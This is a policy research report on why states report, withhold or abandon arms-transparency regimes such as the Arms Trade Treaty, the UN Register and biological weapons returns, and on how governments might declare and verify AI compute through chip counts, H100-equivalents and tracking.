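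A state can also leave out half of what the treaty requires and still count as compliant. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although it ranked among the ten largest importers of small arms late in that period. It first reported imports of major weapons for 2022 and of small arms for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett still include it among the 67 states in full compliance, because they check whether a state has submitted every report it owed, whatever the reports contain.

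### The falling reporting rate

By October 2025, parties had submitted 87 per cent of the reports due for 2015 but only 69 per cent of those due for 2023. When Nijs presented new figures in August 2026, late reports had raised the rate for 2023 to 72 per cent. The rate was 69 per cent for 2024 and, so far, 61 per cent for 2025 (70 of 115 reports).

These figures exaggerate the decline, because states have had a decade to send late reports for 2015 but had only three months for 2025. Nijs also gives a fairer comparison, the rate at the first conference after each deadline, usually in late August. That rate fell from 72 per cent for 2015 to 54 per cent for 2017 and has since stayed between 54 and 64 per cent, with no clear downward trend.

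Most of the remaining decline comes from the treaty's growth. The ATT's *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a reporting rate for 2024 of 68 per cent as of March 2026. Among the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015, the rate was 83 per cent, only slightly below their 87 per cent for 2015. The newer members must have reported at a rate of about 50 per cent. The treaty's secretariat noted that many of the states that have joined lack an established national system for controlling arms transfers. Without one, they may have no office that keeps the figures.

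By October 2025, 23 states had never submitted an annual report, and 17 of them were least developed countries or small island states. Grenada, for example, had missed all ten of its reports. Grenada is very unlikely to be hiding an arms build-up, and a legal duty to report has little effect on a government with nobody to compile the data. Outside help and repeated reminders may eventually get such states to report. The Central African Republic and Togo sent their first reports in 2026, eight or nine years after they were first due to report.

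The other parties can offer little besides encouragement and money. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on the August conference records that they repeated that they expected everyone to report promptly. They also urged states with difficulties to use the treaty's trust fund, which has paid for 119 national projects of various kinds.

### Private reports

Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty provides that reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties by the Secretariat". It doesn't specify whether the public should see them, and parties have treated publication as optional. Only 7 per cent of the first reports, which parties submitted in 2016 for 2015, are private. That share rose every year, reaching 34 per cent for 2020.

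The share of private reports has since levelled off at around 30 per cent. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), an account from a British conference centre, describes a "consistent trend toward private reporting", but this fits the treaty's first six years better than the last five. The working group noted a renewed rise in March 2026, to 31 per cent, but Nijs puts the share for 2025 at 30 per cent, so the change is too small to mean much.

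Governments seldom switch between public and private reporting. Ten of the 22 governments that reported privately for 2024 have never published a treaty report, among them China, Brazil and Nigeria. Finland, however, reported publicly for seven years, kept its 2022 report private, published only its exports for 2023 and then published its full report for 2024. Greece also returned to public reporting, while Paraguay switched to private reports.

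Private reports still give other members some information. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are parties to the treaty, so their officials can read what China submits. Officials from the United States, Russia and India, which are not parties, cannot read it, and neither can independent researchers. China's report can therefore reassure several of its neighbours, but not its main rival, the United States.

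Ten of the 22 private reporters (Albania, Brazil, China, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal and Slovakia) still published data on their 2024 transfers through the Register. So a state that keeps its treaty report private doesn't necessarily refuse to publish elsewhere. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some governments want to keep their small arms exports private. That could explain China's choice, since its Register report covered only exports of major weapons. It doesn't explain the choices of Brazil, Lithuania and Slovakia, which all published small arms exports in the Register and may keep their treaty reports private largely out of habit.

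Outsiders cannot compare the public and private reports, so the overlap does not show that they match. The overlap is also weak evidence that voluntary requests produce more openness than legal duties. The other 12 private reporters had sent nothing to the Register for that year, although one of them, the State of Palestine, is not eligible to report to it.

### Security and commercial exemptions

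Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty lets states omit "commercially sensitive or national security information" even from public reports. The article defines neither term, so each government decides what qualifies. States that use the treaty's recommended form are asked whether they left anything out, and can choose whether to explain.

The war in Ukraine has shown how differently governments use this exemption. At least five withheld information about arms they sent to Ukraine in 2024:

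- Belgium named the missiles it had sent, the AIM-9M Sidewinder, but not how many.
- The Netherlands declared exports of F-16 combat aircraft, air defence equipment and heavy machine guns without giving numbers, and cited its security regulations.
- Poland left out all its donations to Ukraine.
- Australia and Denmark left the number of items blank for some exports, without saying why.

Governments understandably withhold these numbers, since Russia could read them too. Belgium still reported what kind of weapon Ukraine received, while Poland reported only that there were donations. Stohl and Bramlett recommend that governments review each transfer separately and publish partial information where they can, such as a value instead of a quantity. Australia did this for the armed drones it sent to Ukraine.

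The commercial exemption could matter more for compute than for weapons. Private companies supply most AI chips and run many of the data centres that governments use, so they could ask a government to treat quantities, prices and locations as trade secrets.

### How much detail the reports contain

The ATT Monitor, a non-governmental project that analyses the treaty's public reports, applies a stricter test. It calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if the report meets five conditions:

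1. The report is public.
2. It breaks transfers down by type of weapon.
3. It names the trading partners.
4. It indicates whether the figures are for authorised or actual transfers.
5. It gives the number of items or their value.

Only 26 states, or 23 per cent of those that owed a report for 2024, met all five. Alexandra Marksteiner, a researcher at the project, announced the result in August 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). She said this was the lowest share since the treaty entered into force, down from almost half for 2015, and that only a third of the parties had sent a public report on time.

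The rise in private reports accounts for part of that fall, because they all fail the first condition. However, *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement that the civil society coalition Control Arms delivered to the August conference, notes that more states than the year before broke their transfers down by weapon type and separated authorised transfers from actual ones. A report has to meet all five conditions, so more states can meet these two while fewer meet all five.

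States fail the other conditions simply by leaving out details. Three of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024 did not indicate whether their figures were for authorised or actual exports. Norway gave the destination of several exports as "multiple states", so a reader can't compare those entries with any one buyer's report.

Often there is no buyer's report to compare with the seller's. Marksteiner said her project counted about 500,000 exported major weapons in the public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 imported ones, because many of the largest importers have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty.

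### Military spending reports

The UN General Assembly created the UN Report on Military Expenditures in 1980. Governments had been discussing cuts in military budgets, and when those proposals failed, the report became mainly a confidence-building measure, according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*. Reporting is still voluntary. The Assembly "calls upon" all members to report by 30 April each year, and UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) repeats the request. A government can fill in a detailed table or a simpler one, give a single total, or file a nil return if it has no armed forces.

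*A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022) puts peak participation in 2002, when 81 states reported. The UN's yearly compilations count only the reports received by publication, and late reports raise the numbers somewhat. The 2004 edition contained 67 reports, the 2012 edition 30 and the 2019 edition 28. The count then recovered to 54 in the 2024 edition and to 62, or 32 per cent of UN members, in July 2025 (United Nations, *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures*, 2025).

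Eight of those 62 reports were nil returns, which declare no military spending. Two of the eight came from Kuwait and Liberia, which both have armed forces, so a high count can include reports that are plainly wrong. The five biggest spenders, the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India, accounted for 60 per cent of the world's military spending in 2024, but only Germany had reported. Wezeman and Wezeman found in their review of 2023 that the United States had not reported since it sent its figures for 2015.

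Wezeman and colleagues found that 152 of 168 states had published their military budgets in official sources at home, but only 43 had reported to the UN for 2020. Most of the states that did not report had therefore made their budgets public, and a researcher can usually find the figures on a finance ministry's website. Governments publish much less about their stocks of weapons, so a missing holdings report to the Register is harder to replace.

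Reports to both the Register and the military spending instrument increased in 2023, after UNODA had made special efforts to encourage participation. Treaty parties were forwarding their reports only to the Register, and no treaty supplies the UN with figures on military spending, so forwarding can't explain the rise in spending reports. UNODA's reminders and training probably contributed to the Register's recovery as well. The spending report also complicates the idea that stand-alone measures lose members, since more than half of its participants stopped reporting and many later resumed, although it wasn't attached to any other measure.

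### Biological weapons returns

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members promised to send each other annual returns, which now cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The ban is legally binding, but the promise to send returns is only politically binding.

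In 1987, the first year, 17 states submitted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the United Nations' *Championing disarmament*, the number had reached 105 by 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. Some of the increase came from the convention's growth from a little over 100 members to almost 190, but the share of members submitting returns also rose, from about one in six to about six in ten.

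Better administration probably explains the rest. The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when its members agreed to set up a small support unit that reminds governments of the deadline and helps them with the forms. Members revised the forms in 2011, and governments can now file online. Diplomats can also ask each other about missing returns at the convention's yearly meetings. The totals alone can't show how much each change contributed.

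The number of states that submit biological weapons returns overstates how much they disclose. A government can mark a section "nothing to declare", or "nothing new to declare" since its last return, and still count as having taken part. Nobody routinely checks the contents. Each state also decides whether to publish its return or share it only with other members, and many choose not to publish.

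Of these instruments, the biological weapons returns are the closest in subject to a declaration of compute, because a laboratory, like a data centre, can do civilian or military work without looking different from outside. States have become more willing to list such sites over almost four decades, but about two in five members still submitted no return in 2024.

### The same states under different rules

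Reporting rates are higher where states have promised to report. The table also includes the Register and the exchange of military budgets among OSCE states under the Vienna Document. Wezeman and Wezeman found that 46 of the 57 OSCE states had shared their 2022 budgets in this exchange.

| Report | Legal force | States reporting | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE military budgets, for 2022 | Politically binding | 46 of 57 | 81% |
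| Arms Trade Treaty, for 2024 | Legally binding | 78 of 113 | 69% |
| Biological weapons returns, in 2024 | Politically binding, under a legally binding ban | 113 of almost 190 | About 60% |
| UN Register, for 2024 | Voluntary | 76 of 193 | 39% |
| UN military spending report, by July 2025 | Voluntary | 62 of 193 | 32% |

The promises may not have caused the reporting, because governments choose which treaties to join, and those willing and able to report are probably more likely to join one that requires it. A fairer test is to compare how the same states behave under different rules.

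Military spending reports allow a rough comparison of how OSCE states respond to a voluntary request and to a political commitment. All of these states except the Holy See belong to the UN, and 38 of those 56 (68 per cent) appear in the UN's list of voluntary spending reports for July 2025. Under the OSCE's political commitment, 81 per cent reported. Among the UN's other 137 members, only 24 (18 per cent) reported to the UN. The commitment may therefore have raised reporting somewhat, but by much less than the gap between OSCE states and other UN members. The years don't match exactly, and the OSCE exchange is confidential, which may also make governments more willing to take part.

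Reports on arms transfers in 2020 provide another test, because treaty parties could not yet have their reports forwarded to the UN. By the end of August 2021, about 57 parties had reported under the treaty. Wezeman and Wezeman count only 41 states, including non-parties, that reported to the Register in all of 2021. At least 16 governments therefore compiled figures for the treaty but did not report to the Register. This is the best evidence here that a legal duty produces reports, but it is not conclusive, since some governments may have skipped the Register because they had already reported under the treaty.

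None of these comparisons can show how the largest military powers would respond to a legal duty to report, because most of those powers have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which imposes one. The ATT Secretariat calculates that 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters have joined, but they account for less than half of the trade. The United States signed the treaty and then notified the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Russia and India have not joined either. China joined, and by October 2025 it had submitted every report it owed, all privately.

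## Why states report, withhold and leave

Whether a regime is legally binding only partly explains why states report, withhold or leave. The table compares the regimes and lists the reasons governments or officials gave when states stopped reporting or never began.

| Regime | Legal force | What states disclose | Who sees it | How others check it | Who stopped or stayed away | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
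| UN Register | Voluntary | Arms transfers; holdings and home production optional | Public | Comparing sellers' and buyers' reports | United States (2026); many small states over two decades | US: contrary to its interests. Small states: lack of staff, little relevance |
| Vienna Document | Politically binding | Forces, bases, major weapons, exercises | Member states | Inspections and evaluation visits | Russia (visits in 2022, data in 2023); later Ukraine | Russia: Covid-19, then other states' breaches and the risk of strikes |
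| Open Skies Treaty | Legally binding, with a right to leave | Territory, through observation flights | Members | Shared crews, certified sensors | United States (2020), Russia (2021) | US: Russian breaches. Russia: the US exit and possible leaks |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Legally binding | Arms transfers, including small arms | Public, or parties only | Comparing sellers' and buyers' reports | 23 parties that had never reported by October 2025 | Many lack a national system for arms control |
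| UN military spending report | Voluntary | Military budgets | Public | Comparison with published budgets | More than half of participants after 2002, many of them temporarily | No single reason |
| Biological weapons returns | Politically binding, under a binding ban | Laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, outbreaks | Members, or public | No routine check | About two in five members in 2024 | No single reason |

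The reasons states give are weak evidence of their motives, because officials choose them to suit an audience. States' actions are better evidence. Russia cited the pandemic when it turned inspectors away, but its army was holding massive manoeuvres at the time.

### Paperwork and its uses

The Register's long decline fits well with administrative burden as a cause. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) reports that nil returns made up 59 per cent of submissions in 2000 to 2003 but only 10 per cent for 2020. At about 120 reports a year in the early 2000s, roughly 70 states were filing nil returns and 50 were listing transfers. If about 50 states reported for 2020, some 45 of them listed transfers. The number of states listing transfers therefore barely changed, and almost all of the decline came from states with no major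 weapons to report. Those states are unlikely to have stopped reporting to hide an arms build-up.

The experts who reviewed the Register in 2022 also blamed staff shortages and the growing number of other reports, and said the UN office running the Register had little capacity to help. Better software has not solved this. Nijs shows that governments used the Arms Trade Treaty's online reporting tool for only 13 reports for 2018 and 6 for 2025. They have used the checkbox that spares them a second report far more often.

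The work of reporting does not explain why Russia stopped sending Vienna Document data. It had compiled the figures for three decades, and its general staff presumably still needs the same information about its own forces. Even for small states, the work only partly explains why they fail to report, since a nil return takes little effort and can remain valid for three years. A government that does not file one probably sees little point in doing so.

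The 2022 experts also found that some governments lacked commitment because the Register did not seem to help with their own security priorities, such as terrorism and organised crime. A small island state seems to gain little by declaring every year that it bought no tanks, although UNODA's *Transparency in armaments* presents openness as equally important for countries that trade few weapons or none. States in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean were reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty when few or none of them reported to the Register. Holtom and colleagues attribute this largely to the treaty's full coverage of small arms, which cause these regions more trouble than tanks do. But the treaty also makes reporting a legal duty, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the coverage of small arms contributed.

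Data from the Register have sometimes been useful. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya. Shortly before, Ukraine had declared deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in its report for 2007. Journalists and arms specialists established that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Because Ukraine's report was public, Kenyans could debate what their government had done, and diplomats could raise the matter in private. Participation in the Register still kept falling.

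Heavy use of a transparency regime can even lead a state to stop taking part. Russia closed its bases to inspectors only after Ukraine and Latvia had used the Vienna Document to question its military build-up. A government with something to hide will find it easier to stay in a regime that nobody uses.

### The security cost of openness

The security risk of disclosure explains most of the gaps in reports on arms for Ukraine, since Russia could read the reports too. But governments judged that risk differently, and withholding data for "national security" involved a fair amount of political choice. Germany at first gave no details of the equipment it sent to Ukraine in 2022. By October of that year, it was regularly updating a public list of what it had delivered and planned to send, as Holtom and colleagues note. France and Spain had announced military aid by then but had not officially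 published specific data.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show how a real security cost can prevent an agreement that would leave both sides better off. In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to stop it. They bargain over and over, and each round has four steps:

1. A either offers B concessions or ends the bargaining by attacking or building up its own forces.
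2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting data, and whether to accept the offer.
3. B decides in secret whether to pay for a new weapons programme, which may succeed or fail in that round.
4. A may detect the attempt. It is more likely to do so if B is open, but it may then also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

Under an agreement, B does not arm, and A keeps making generous offers as long as it detects no cheating. B will keep its side only if secret arming does not pay:

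δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance. A withdraws it if B's programme succeeds and becomes obvious, which has probability λ, or if the programme has not yet succeeded but A detects it, which has probability τ given that it has not succeeded. The right side is what B can expect to gain. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, k is the cost of trying, and δ makes the next round count slightly less than the present one. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher when B can arm quickly or when the new weapons would make a large difference.

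The security requirement limits how much transparency a state will accept. The more state A learns about state B, the better A would do in a war against B, and beyond some level of openness A would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. A cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned, so B refuses to be that open.

In the model, the two states reach no agreement when A's own intelligence gives it less than the minimum chance of detection it needs, and that minimum is higher than the maximum B can safely allow. Suppose A needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme in each round, and its spies and satellites give it 30 per cent. If B can safely allow enough access to raise the chance to 70 per cent, they can agree on any level of access that gives A a chance between 60 and 70 per cent. If B's safe limit is 45 per cent, no inspection scheme will work,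 and both will spend money on an arms race that neither wanted.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

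Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers did agree to limit their battleships, which spies could count without inspections because the ships took years to build, mostly in the open.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspectors could learn under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. They instead proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

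Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the cases show that officials worried about the trade-off but are weaker evidence of how often it decided the outcome. Their model also concerns agreements to limit weapons, whereas the Register and the Vienna Document set no limits. It still treats voluntary reports as a form of openness, and a government that writes its own report can always disclose only what is safe. The report may then reveal too little to reassure anyone. Russia reported to the Register that it had delivered 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but did not name the type, while Belarus identified its four for Serbia as MiG-29s.

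The trade-off cannot explain the missing nil returns, since a state with no transfers exposes nothing by saying so. Coe and Vaynman also leave the budgetary cost of monitoring out of their model, because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. That is reasonable for great powers, but a ministry with one overworked official has to weigh the time a report takes against that official's other tasks.

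### Reciprocity

Russia's exit from Open Skies is the best example of a state leaving because it lost reciprocity, since American allies could still photograph Russia after it had lost its flights over the United States. NATO members suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on the day Russia's withdrawal from it took effect, and they gave a similar reason. They would otherwise have had to keep limiting their forces and sharing data with Russia when it no longer had to do the same.

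Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document does not fit, because Russia closed its bases to inspectors before other states cut it off.

Reciprocity matters less in a public register, because a state that reports nothing to the UN can still read everyone else's reports. This gives states one less reason to report, but it also gives the others little reason to follow when one state leaves. About as many states reported to the Register for 2025, after the American withdrawal, as for the year before.

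### Regimes that stand alone and regimes tied to a treaty

The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters found that transparency measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, but that measures linked to an international agreement become weak when states abrogate that agreement. These findings are among the first from the Board's 2026–2027 work on confidence-building measures, and appear in the United Nations' interim report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), published in July. The Board's members include experts from China, Russia and the United States.

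To support the first half of this finding, the Board contrasted the military spending report, in which participation has fluctuated, with the Register, which has kept its value by sharing reports with the Arms Trade Treaty. But participation in the spending report recovered without the support of a treaty, which weakens that contrast. The long growth in returns under the biological weapons treaty, which has its own staff and yearly meetings, is better evidence.

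When Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, it also stopped taking part in the treaty's data exchange and inspections. Other states still had access to Russian bases until 2022 under the Vienna Document, which did not depend on the treaty. A transparency measure can therefore benefit from a treaty's staff and meetings and still do better with a separate legal basis. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has a separate legal basis, though it would still lose many reports if the Arms Trade Treaty collapsed.

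Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center told the Board that transparency norms for conventional arms in general were under pressure worldwide and that some states were withdrawing from reporting. The Board wants to revive these reporting instruments, and recommends regular reporting, institutional support and help for states with few staff. It also thinks that transparency alone, once considered a safeguard in itself, no longer holds governments to account amid so much information and disinformation.

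For AI, the Board suggests borrowing from older measures: voluntary declarations, notification of incidents, crisis communication channels and shared terminology. It expects such steps to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term. It has not settled which actors they should cover, or whether they should address safety risks, security risks or both. It warns that states with little technical capacity may be unable to take part, which would create a two-tier system. It also warns that governments will need the expertise of the companies that build the technology. Its report does not discuss declaring chips or data centres. Full recommendations are due in June 2027.

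### Whether transparency only follows good relations

All of this assumes that a regime's design matters. Sceptics reply that states are open with each other when relations are good and stop when relations sour. If they are right, the decline of these regimes teaches us little about how to build a better one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder claim that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

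The dates lend the sceptics considerable support. Governments created the Vienna Document, the Register and the Open Skies Treaty between 1990 and 1992, as the Cold War was ending. The United States and Russia left Open Skies after years of worsening relations, and Russia closed its bases to inspectors a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine. No change to the inspection quotas would have kept those bases open. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore who briefed the Advisory Board, called it the central paradox of confidence-building that states need the measures most when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate.

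Hostile states have negotiated transparency before. Graef describes the European security talks that opened in Madrid in November 1980, a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Poland declared martial law during the talks, President Reagan refused to carry on with "business as usual", and the meeting broke off for most of 1982. Neutral countries then drafted a compromise that gave NATO governments both stronger human rights commitments and the arms talks they needed to satisfy their voters. In 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, the two blocs agreed to hold the Stockholm conference, which produced the first binding inspections in Europe. The conference finished only in September 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, so better relations may well have been necessary to reach an agreement.

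Coe and Vaynman's model also counts against Trachtenberg's version. They assume that two states have opposed interests, and find that an agreement is still always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is arming. On their account, rivalry blocks a deal mainly by making it dangerous to reveal anything else. That danger varies by weapon, and negotiators can sometimes reduce it, as they did with the missile sensor.

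The sceptics' view that participation depends on great-power relations fits the Register's record worst. Participation fell through the 2000s, when relations between the major powers were far better than they are now, and reached its low point for 2020. It began to recover with the reports for 2021, which were due in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the sceptics were right, it should have fallen again, yet even Russia reported that summer. But the recovery came almost entirely from parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, so it does not show that a better reporting form would bring rivals back.

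Relations with rivals do not explain the American exits very well. Poland and the Baltic states had more to fear from Russia than the United States did, but they stayed in the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left the Register as part of a mass withdrawal from international bodies, so a dispute with a rival is not needed to explain that exit.

The sceptics are largely right about Russia and NATO, but not about the hundred or so governments whose reports to the Register have lapsed. Most of those governments had no enemy to hide from and stopped because reporting brought them little, so for them design clearly matters. There is much less evidence for the opposite claim, that transparency creates good relations. Three decades of data exchange did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, though the exchange may have prevented crises elsewhere that nobody can count.

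India and Pakistan are the clearest example of enemies that have kept declaring. The Advisory Board cites their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations as an example of a measure suited to its region. Under the agreement, the two governments began exchanging lists of those installations in January 1992 and continued after the 1999 Kargil war. Each list goes only to the other government, and neither side inspects anything. The exchange has lasted partly because it requires so little, and outsiders cannot tell whether either list is complete.

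## AI compute as something to declare, and what is disclosed now

India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear installations because both governments know roughly what belongs on them. Governments have no such shared understanding of what a declaration of AI compute should include. They could declare their sites, their chips, the chips' combined performance or the chips' electricity use, and a government could look strong on one measure and weak on another.

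### Choosing a unit

Listing sites would be simplest, and other governments could compare the list with satellite images. But one site may hold 500 chips and another 100,000. Counting chips tells readers more, although a new chip can do more than twice as much work as one from 2022. Analysts therefore often convert chips to H100-equivalents. Their yardstick is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research institute, uses this formula:

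H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of one chip ÷ operations per second of one H100)

Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the maximum speeds in their specifications for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are short but precise enough for much AI work. If a chip cannot do 8-bit calculations, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

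Suppose that a defence ministry owns one data centre with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 newer chips. To convert these into H100-equivalents and then into electricity, assume that:

- each newer chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, like the TPUv7
- an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a newer chip up to 1,000
- the whole site, with its servers, network and cooling, draws twice as much power as the chips alone, which is Epoch's rule of thumb
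- the ministry has installed every chip and runs them all at full power

The 5,000 newer chips count as 11,500 H100-equivalents, which brings the total to 21,500 with the 10,000 H100s. The H100s draw 7 megawatts and the newer chips draw 5, so the chips draw 12 megawatts together, and the whole site draws 24. The ministry could truthfully declare one site, 15,000 chips, 21,500 H100-equivalents or 24 megawatts.

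Converting power back into compute is much less reliable. An analyst who knew only that the site drew 24 megawatts would estimate about 17,000 H100-equivalents assuming all the chips were H100s, and about 28,000 assuming all were the newer kind. If the building actually housed ordinary servers for payroll and email, the correct figure would be close to zero. Megawatts are more useful as a rough upper limit on compute, since a government can't run chips without electricity.

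H100-equivalents also have a weakness, which is that the formula uses only a chip's rated speed. Epoch AI cautions that different chips have different strengths. A chip with little memory or slow connections to other chips may fall well short of its rated speed when thousands of them work together.

The most useful declaration would therefore list the number of chips of each model. Readers could then convert the figures to H100 equivalents themselves, and redo the conversion with a newer chip once the H100 is too old to be a useful comparison. But governments would find this version the hardest to accept, because it would show which foreign suppliers a state depends on and, if the state is under export controls, which restricted chips it had obtained.

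### How compute differs from tanks and aircraft

Most AI chips belong to companies, unlike tanks, which belong to armed forces. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The other 29 per cent includes Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and AI developers with their own chips, as well as governments, so governments must own well under 29 per cent. Epoch does not report their share separately.

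Epoch AI does not break its figures down by country, because companies often build data centres outside their home country. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the compute it counts, so the total American-owned share is at least that high, but some of that compute is abroad. Its China category covers chips that it infers were sold to companies based there, which it distinguishes from chips owned by the Chinese government.

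Even where the owner is known, it may be unclear whether the state controls the machines. The Italian energy company Eni owns two of the ten fastest supercomputers on the main public ranking, and the Italian state is Eni's largest shareholder. Italy could reasonably include those machines in a declaration or leave them out. The same choice would matter far more in China, where state-owned telecoms firms run large cloud businesses.

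A state can also use compute without owning any. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A defence ministry could do the same and truthfully declare that it owned no chips. If the rules also covered rented chips, two governments might declare the same ones, for example when a state-owned data centre in one country leased capacity to a ministry in another. A rental contract may also last only a few hours, so a ministry could let its contracts lapse just before the counting date.

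AI chips become outdated much faster than weapons. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, but by January 2026 it brought in less than 10 per cent of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The world's stock of AI compute doubles about every seven months, with a likely range of six to eight, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data. At that rate, a government that bought no chips for a year, and lost none, would see its share of the world total fall by more than two thirds.

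This growth makes slow reporting a much bigger problem for AI compute than for tanks. News of a delivery could take almost seventeen months to appear on the Register's timetable, and the world's stock of AI compute would grow more than fivefold in that time.

A total also does not show what the chips are for, and even a detailed public description of a machine may not. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists work on a state-owned supercomputer in Shenzhen that includes climate forecasting, drug discovery and simulating the airflow around a whole aircraft. All of this work may be civilian, but engineers could use the same kind of airflow simulation to design a fighter jet.

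### What makes compute easier to track

Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear industry. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. If a few firms reported who bought their chips, other governments could check most declarations against those sales, much as the Register lets readers compare exporters' and importers' figures.

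Chip sales would be easier to cross-check than many arms sales because manufacturers usually give each chip a serial number. A seller and a buyer could match individual chips instead of arguing about whether two totals refer to the same delivery. Belfield proposes an international registry of advanced chips with unique identifiers, backed later by random audits.

The largest data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. No government could build such a site without visible construction, new power lines and a lot of cooling equipment.

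A government could try to hide its compute by spreading it over many smaller sites. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They expect developers will increasingly be able to train one AI system across several locations, perhaps with only 5,000 chips at each. Based on the H100 figures above, such a site would need about 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use.

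Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm where declared chips are. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but it needs the host's permission. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, since replies take longer to travel greater distances. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Most existing chips would also need extra hardware or replacement. Both methods work only for chips that somebody has already located, so they can't reveal a stockpile a state obtained secretly.

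### How well outsiders can estimate stocks

Without declarations, the best public figures come from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then converts each chip model to H100-equivalents. The total published in January 2026 was more than 15 million, and The Decoder reports that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power. In May, Epoch's Josh You (2026) put the stock at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If the stock has kept doubling every seven months, it is now close to 40 million.

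Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners using capital spending, financial disclosures and what it knows about the largest data centres, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median result and a range that excludes the highest and lowest 5 per cent. The ownership data run from early 2022 to the end of 2025 and are weaker for the early years.

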